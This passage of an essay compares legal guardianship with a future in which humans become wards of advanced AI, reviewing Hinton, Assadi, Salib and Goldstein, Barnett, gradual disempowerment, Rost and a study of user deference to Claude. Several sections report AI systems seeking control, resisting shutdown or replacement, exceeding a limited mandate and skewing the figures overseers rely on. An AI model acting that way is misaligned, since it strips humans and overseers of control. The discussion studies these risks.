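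Estlund's combined rule protects Martin from even a brilliant manager, because Martin is above the minimum. It also protects people below the minimum from useless guardians. Ruth might have fallen below it while she was confused, but a guardian like April Parks would not have improved her decisions. The combined rule is better than either simpler test, though Estlund does not say where the minimum lies or how large the improvement must be.

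Estlund's main subject is epistocracy, or rule by the wise, which he defines as a system with an unusually high standard of competence for voting. Its opponents often say that it treats citizens like children. Estlund finds this objection weaker than it looks, because a person's vote helps make laws that bind everyone else. Martin's investments mostly affect Martin, so his right to choose for himself there does not prove that he has a right to vote.

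A better argument for Martin's vote is that nobody should have legal power over him that he does not also have over them. Estlund calls this relation "symmetrical subjection". Democracy leaves people under the power of others but gives everyone an equal share of that power. A seat-belt law is paternalistic but symmetrical, because the voters who support it must obey it too. The prescription rule that worried Schrag is similar, since it restricts nearly everyone and makes nobody a ward. Guardianship is asymmetrical, because Ruth's guardian has power over her and she has none over the guardian. People can therefore support seat-belt laws without having to accept guardians.

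Children are an awkward case for this argument because they must obey laws but cannot vote. Most people justify this by saying that children lack the competence to vote, which accepts that voting can require some competence. Estlund concludes that defenders of democracy must explain why the required level of competence should not be higher. One defence is that epistocracy would create a permanent social hierarchy among adults. That is a real drawback, but he asks whether avoiding it would be worthwhile if the wise would govern far more justly.

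Estlund's own defence, published in 2009, is that nobody may impose a political system on people who have reasonable grounds for rejecting it. If only educated people could vote, others could reasonably suspect that these voters were unrepresentative in ways that made their judgment worse. This argument works well against rulers chosen for their education, because their superiority is always open to doubt. It would work less well against enhanced people if their superiority were so obvious that no reasonable person could deny it. Estlund acknowledges this kind of challenge and does not claim to have answered it.

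However, greater ability would not make enhanced people loyal to anyone else. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* that some enhancements could make people better citizens, for example by making them more tolerant. But they also take seriously the worry that unequal access could produce an elite that used its political expertise for its own benefit. Such an elite would be well placed to raise the demands of ordinary life until most people fell below Estlund's minimum. It could then genuinely meet his other condition, because it would cope much better than they could with the world it had designed.

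## Humans as wards of advanced AI

AI systems could take the place of Wikler's enhanced majority. If they became far better than people at running businesses, investing money and choosing medical treatment, they could hold the power to make these decisions while humans kept their property, an income and good care.

Suppose Martin reaches eighty in such a world. He still owns his house and savings, and he has more money and better doctors than Ruth had. But an AI system invests his savings, decides whether to sell the house and chooses his treatment, and it can cancel any contract he signs. Martin is a ward because, unlike a rich man whose staff manage his affairs, he can't overrule or dismiss the system.

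Martin may live very comfortably, while the better-known fears about AI are that machines will kill people or leave them destitute. Some people have proposed something like his position as the best outcome available.

### AI mothers and human babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers give AI systems maternal instincts (Shibu, 2025, *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'*). He expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he doubts that people could keep a superintelligent one obedient. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that most AI mothers would not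 want to remove the maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die".

According to *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026), Hinton repeated the idea on Canadian radio in February 2026. He returned to it in his Gödel Lecture in Vienna later that year.

A baby has some control over its mother because crying gets it fed, but she decides what the crying means and where they both live. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", and a ward can't fire its guardian either. His proposal addresses the most common fault in guardians, which is not caring about the ward. But a child's wardship ends at eighteen, while humans under Hinton's proposal would always remain wards.

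Boran finds the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural in women. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that maternal feeling depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it. But a machine might protect people reliably for reasons unrelated to hormones. It is harder to know that it would keep protecting them once its incentives changed. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to solve this with a network that first learns to care, after which its own reward can no longer change the caring. A guardian with fixed goodwill is safer than one whose goodwill depends on fees, but if developers permanently built in a mistaken idea of what is good for people, no ward could argue the guardian out of it.

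Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Care and agency need not conflict. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) adopts the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good carer supports the other person's developing ability to act for themselves, instead of aiming at a particular result. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that humans could instead lose the know-how to run their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

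Rousse also discusses the writer Brian Christian, who expects AI systems to become our carers once they are more capable than we are, and who stresses that carers often override a person's immediate wishes for their overall good. Parents do this to toddlers, but they expect the toddlers to make their own decisions eventually. Rousse thinks that people need practice at committing themselves when the outcome is uncertain, and that a system which always picks the best option takes that practice away. Defenders of supported decision-making make much the same argument about guardians. If they are right, even a loving AI mother could make her wards less competent, which would then give her better grounds for keeping them as wards.

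### A licence to own property

Hinton's mothers would take charge because somebody had built them to. *Guardianship* (2026), a short and deliberately provocative post on programmer Ilmari Heikkinen's blog, art with code, suggests that humans could also become wards through the courts, as Ruth did. The post combines his own prose with an AI rewrite, followed by a mock proof he labels "The Strawman" and a counterargument.

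Heikkinen takes the point of view of a civilisation that wants to cut costs. It would like to be rid of human owners because they waste money on luxuries and invest badly. It could ignore their property rights, but then AI owners could not rely on property rights either. A law reserving ownership for AIs would be hard to pass. However, the legal system already appoints caretakers for people who cannot manage their assets. Humans could keep their property, much as chimpanzees might own their forest and bees their hives, with AI-run corporations as guardians.

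For fairness, anyone could regain control by passing a test. The candidate would have to write a 1,000-page strategy document, make a profit in a game requiring 100 trades a second, and answer trivia questions after reading every law book in every jurisdiction. The AI rewrite calls the result "voluntary failure".

The mock proof gives humans a capacity of 10 and AI systems a capacity of 100. The economy's complexity starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step, and decision-makers must have at least that much capacity. At step 11 humans no longer qualify, so the law makes them wards. Proof-checking software confirms this result, but that shows only that 10 is less than 11. The proof assumes that complexity keeps rising, that human capacity never does, and that owners must personally understand everything they own. The last assumption is the weakest, because shareholders seldom understand their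 companies in detail. Instead, they hire people who do and keep the power to replace them.

The counterargument, which also has a formal proof, is better. Guardians who run the economy also determine how complicated it is. Once it is too complicated for humans, the licensing law bars them from simplifying it or correcting the guardians' mistakes, so the wardship perpetuates itself.

Heikkinen's test is a joke, but it is a threshold test of the kind guardianship law already uses. If someone else can write the test, humans could be prevented from owning property without a law that bans human ownership.

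### Would weaker AIs defend human property?

One hopeful argument is that AI systems would leave human owners alone for selfish reasons. Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages, make contracts and own things. They would then depend on the security of property in general. If some AIs robbed humans, the others would have to wonder whether they were next. They would also find less to buy, because few would work or invest if they feared losing what they made.

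Assadi asks why the other forty-nine American states do not seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion. They could change the law, and they would win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He cites Soviet Russia's attempt to abolish most private property after 1917, when industrial output fell by about 80%.

In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan tests this argument by suggesting that AIs could rob humans who produce nothing and spare AIs that still work. Assadi replies that weaker AIs will one day be obsolete too, so they will not want a rule that the useless lose everything. The strongest AIs might not have this worry, but a robbery could still provoke something like a general strike by the weaker ones. Filan also points out that people do not spare pigs in the hope that AIs will later spare people.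 Assadi answers that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will certainly know that better AIs are coming. That answer is reasonable, but it requires AIs to think further ahead than we do.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI gets far ahead of everyone else, because it would need nobody's cooperation. The argument also weakens if AIs coordinate well enough to rob humans together without worrying about one another. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, which gives him a commercial interest in an optimistic conclusion but does not make his argument wrong.

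Assadi's essay never mentions guardianship, so applying his argument to it is an inference. The Osage lost millions of dollars to guardians even though their title to the oil stayed secure. Because wards keep title, guardianship seems at first to fall outside Assadi's argument. Other owners don't sell their property in alarm when an American judge appoints another guardian, because they don't expect to become wards themselves.

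Weaker AIs might be less calm about such a law. Heikkinen's mock proof stops at step 20. If it continued, an AI with a capacity of 30 would become a ward at step 31, and the guardian would become one at step 101. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have good reason to oppose a test that keeps getting harder. It would have much less reason to oppose a fixed standard set just above human ability, or a rule that applied only to biological brains. Lawmakers could therefore reassure weaker AIs by choosing either of these, though the AIs might still suspect that the rule could change later.

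An AI's reasons to object would also depend on the standard its guardian had to follow. Assadi supposes that even an AI that cared only about paperclips would work, save and spend its money on them. A guardian using substituted judgment would keep buying paperclips for the AI, perhaps at a better price, but one using the best-interests standard might decide that the AI had enough and stop.

On balance, Assadi's argument is much stronger for humans keeping title to their property than for humans keeping control of it. Weaker AIs would have strong reasons to resist open theft, but less reason to resist guardianship, because only some kinds of it would threaten them.

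### Trade between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein also argue that AIs should have rights to contract, own property and sue for injuries, but they rely on trade rather than on fear of being next. They begin with current law, under which companies own their AI systems. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by only 40%, the owner will want to switch it off and replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can expect this and has a reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack even though both would have preferred peace.

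Salib and Goldstein propose many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, instead of a grand peace treaty, which would not help because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trade is worth 10 a year to each side, and that destroying the other side would bring a single gain of 50 and end all trade. Peace would then bring a larger total gain if trade lasted more than five years.

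This argument depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might have something to sell even if AIs were better at everything. If an AI could earn $1,000 an hour on research, it would lose money by spending an hour on work that a person would do for $40. This holds only while computing power is scarce, since otherwise the AI could run another copy of itself to do the lower-paid work.

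Trade protects people less against guardianship, which Salib and Goldstein do not have in mind, than against being destroyed. A guardian gets control of the ward's assets without a war, and need not lose the ward's labour, since a ward can go on working, as Britney Spears did. A ward generally cannot make a binding contract, so if humans became wards, they would lose the legal power that peace with AI depends on.

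Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only protective rights, such as a right not to be switched off arbitrarily. They conclude that these rights would not prevent conflict between humans and AIs, partly because humans could not credibly promise to honour them as AIs grew more capable. Humans under AI guardians would face the same problem in reverse, since they would have less reason to rely on a promise of good care if they could not enforce it and had nothing to withhold.

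One safeguard remains in their scheme because they think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary. Humans would still elect the legislature that would have to pass any guardianship law, so the danger would come from humans who could be persuaded or paid to pass it.

### Would losing power peacefully be so bad?

Assadi, Salib and Goldstein all try to keep humans safe. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) asks whether humans need to stay in charge. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and authority but keep their rights and live alongside AIs. He compares the peaceful kind to the decline of the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but many prospered individually because industry created new wealth instead of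 taking theirs.

Barnett argues that an entity's claim to freedom should depend on its mind, not on what it is made of. We let children grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful, so he sees no principled reason to refuse sophisticated AIs the same. He accepts that caution is sensible, because we know far more about how children turn out than about how AIs will.

The comparison with aristocrats supports Barnett only up to a point. A duke who lost his influence could still sell his estate, marry and hire a lawyer. People can lose power relative to others and keep full legal agency, and Barnett's peaceful scenario requires humans to keep their rights. The scenario therefore does not defend wardship, and Barnett's essay contains a good argument against wardship. He says that protecting AIs from abuse would not be enough if they were still "treated as dependents rather than independent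 agents", and it is hard to see why kind treatment should be enough for Martin if it is not enough for an AI.

But Barnett also bases an AI's claim to freedom partly on its maturity and its ability to make informed choices, and he expects AIs to surpass humans in both. If society measured maturity against the wisest minds, adult humans might not count as mature.

### Keeping every right but losing influence

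Humans could also lose control without a law, a test or a guardian. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because they need people. People have some deliberate control through voting and shopping, but the need for their labour matters at least as much. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them alive, reasonably educated and fairly content, but it would not have to if it depended on taxes from AI profits instead.

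Humans can lose power to AI systems without anyone plotting to take it. A company that lets an AI system choose suppliers and investments outcompetes one that waits for human approval, so cautious companies copy it or fail. The resulting wealth pays for lobbying and shapes public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which humans remain wealthy but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the severe outcome, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

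In the milder version Martin's life would look much like a ward's, although he could still legally sell his house and vote. In some respects a ward would be better off. Ruth's guardian owed her a fiduciary duty and had to answer to a judge. Nobody would owe Martin such a duty if he gradually lost his influence over the economy, and he could not ask a court to restore it because no court took it away.

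The argument is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. They reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, while AI could replace human thinking in general. If so, the share's past stability is weak evidence about its future. Shareholders might also keep more influence than the argument implies if AI systems reliably followed their instructions.

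Gradual disempowerment could also lead to formal guardianship. Once AI systems managed nearly all large funds, an owner who overruled the AI would look reckless, and a worried heir could cite that decision in court as evidence that the owner needed a guardian.

### What AI guardians could do better

The history of human guardians is bad enough to make an AI guardian attractive. April Parks went to prison for exploiting her wards, and many courts had nobody to read guardians' accounts. An AI guardian would have no personal debts or relatives to give it a motive for misusing a ward's money. It could record every payment and the reason for it, and an auditor's software could check every account each night. It would also have time for each ward, unlike the overloaded public guardians in Annie Scott's case.

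A court could test an AI guardian before appointing it by giving it thousands of invented wards, including some whose relatives were trying to rob them. No court can test a human candidate this way. If the AI made a mistake with one ward, its makers could correct the mistake for every ward.

These advantages could soon be decisive for a limited job, such as paying Ruth's bills and flagging odd withdrawals, but they are a weaker reason to hand over everything. The company that owns the program would probably charge a fee, and could design the program to favor the company's own investments. A fault would also affect every ward at once, whereas a dishonest human guardian can steal from only a limited number of people. Hinton, who wants AIs to look after us, also expects them to seek control for themselves, so we can't assume they would be free of greed.

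Full records protect the ward only if somebody else can understand them. Records of a bank account are easy to understand, but records of decisions that depend on the AI's greater intelligence may not be.

### Could humans check a far abler guardian?

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines this problem for governments. He imagines a superintelligent AI with authority over one limited area, such as verifying treaties. Humans can suspend or replace it and must reauthorise it periodically. He assumes it sincerely tries to do its job, so his objections apply even to a well-meaning guardian.

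The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised the idea that a class of people with superior knowledge should govern, which he called guardianship. According to Rost, Dahl thought that the required knowledge and virtue were practically impossible for anyone to attain, and that no identifiable group had shown the necessary competence. Schrag distrusts guardians for the same reason. Both objections are weaker against a superintelligent AI, which might have the knowledge, so the case against guardianship would have to rest on something else.

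Rost finds a stronger basis in the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. For Pettit, people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not that person uses it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Similarly, even a perfectly benevolent AI guardian would dominate its wards unless they could effectively contest what it did.

People need some ability to judge a decision in order to contest it. Rost compares a superintelligent AI with a central bank, whose officials know far more about money than most politicians do. Politicians can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint someone else. These checks work separately, so a secretive bank may still have to answer questions. Rost argues that with the AI they would all fail together. People could not follow its reasons or tell whether its answers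 were good, and they might not be able to remove it if it resisted. They would also find it difficult to judge the AI by results, because it could influence the figures they used.

An AI's limited mandate might not stay limited. Legislatures could transfer more decisions to it each time it did well, and it could exceed its powers in an emergency and get everybody's approval afterwards. Each transfer might be democratic and sensible on its own, yet people could end up as wards without anyone having proposed it.

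Rost concludes that the arrangement fails on at least four of his six standards. He thinks better design might fix two of the failures, the drift of its mandate and the risk of relying on a single system, but that the other two, its lack of legitimacy and its domination of the people it governs, need new political theory. Critics could object that an AI was bound to fail standards written for democracies. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union.

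His argument is stronger for government than for the guardianship of one person. Checking a decision is often much easier than making it. A judge of ordinary intelligence can find out whether Ruth's house sold for a fair price, whether the money is in her account and whether her friends are allowed to visit. Checking becomes difficult when the guardian says that a visit would harm her for reasons no human can follow. A court that accepted such reasons would have to presume the guardian's good faith, as the Supreme Court did with Congress in *Lone Wolf*.

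Other AI systems could examine those reasons, and Rost thinks any workable proposal would need several systems checking one another. This could help a great deal if different organisations built the systems and none had a stake in another's success. But humans would then have to trust the checking systems for the same reason they had to trust the guardian. Rost also suggests limiting AI guardians to matters whose results people can see for themselves, which would be prudent.

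### Deferring to a chatbot

No court has made anyone the ward of an AI, but some people already let one make decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked when they wrote the paper. Using a tool that summarises conversations without showing researchers the text, they looked for exchanges that might distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values.

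Severe cases were rare. The most common severe form, potential distortion of a person's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations, or roughly 5,000, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones.

In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner. The assistant supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending, and users seem to have followed them closely. Other users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me".

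Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation. That is worrying if developers train their systems to win approval, but it may mean that some people like being told what to do.

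The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Deference is also not always harmful, as Sharma and colleagues point out, and following good advice can be wise. None of these users was a ward, because they could all ignore the assistant or close the window. But the study suggests that people may not resist gradually handing decisions to an AI, and that some will enjoy it.

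### Age checks and developers' rules

AI companies already treat some adults as minors. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting whether ChatGPT users are under eighteen from signs such as the account's age and the hours when it is active. Likely minors get a more restricted version. The system also applies the restrictions when it is unsure, so some adults are restricted until they prove their age, for example with a selfie. These adults lose little and can fix the error quickly compared with anything Ruth faced. But they have to prove a status that the law already grants them, and the company decides what counts as proof.

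Developers' published rules mostly reject paternalism towards adults. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, the models should generally favour that person's autonomy over their welfare, which is close to Mill's rule. The constitution also tells the models not to undermine human oversight of AI.

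Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around its rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

Such rules would prevent an AI guardian that nobody could remove, if models reliably followed them. But human control of AI does not guarantee that each person controls their own life. A company could follow every rule about shutdown and still run a guardian that Martin cannot dismiss, because the people able to switch it off would work for the company or the court. The companies can also rewrite the rules. For now, a user who dislikes being treated as a child can switch to another company's assistant,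 whereas Ruth could not switch guardians.
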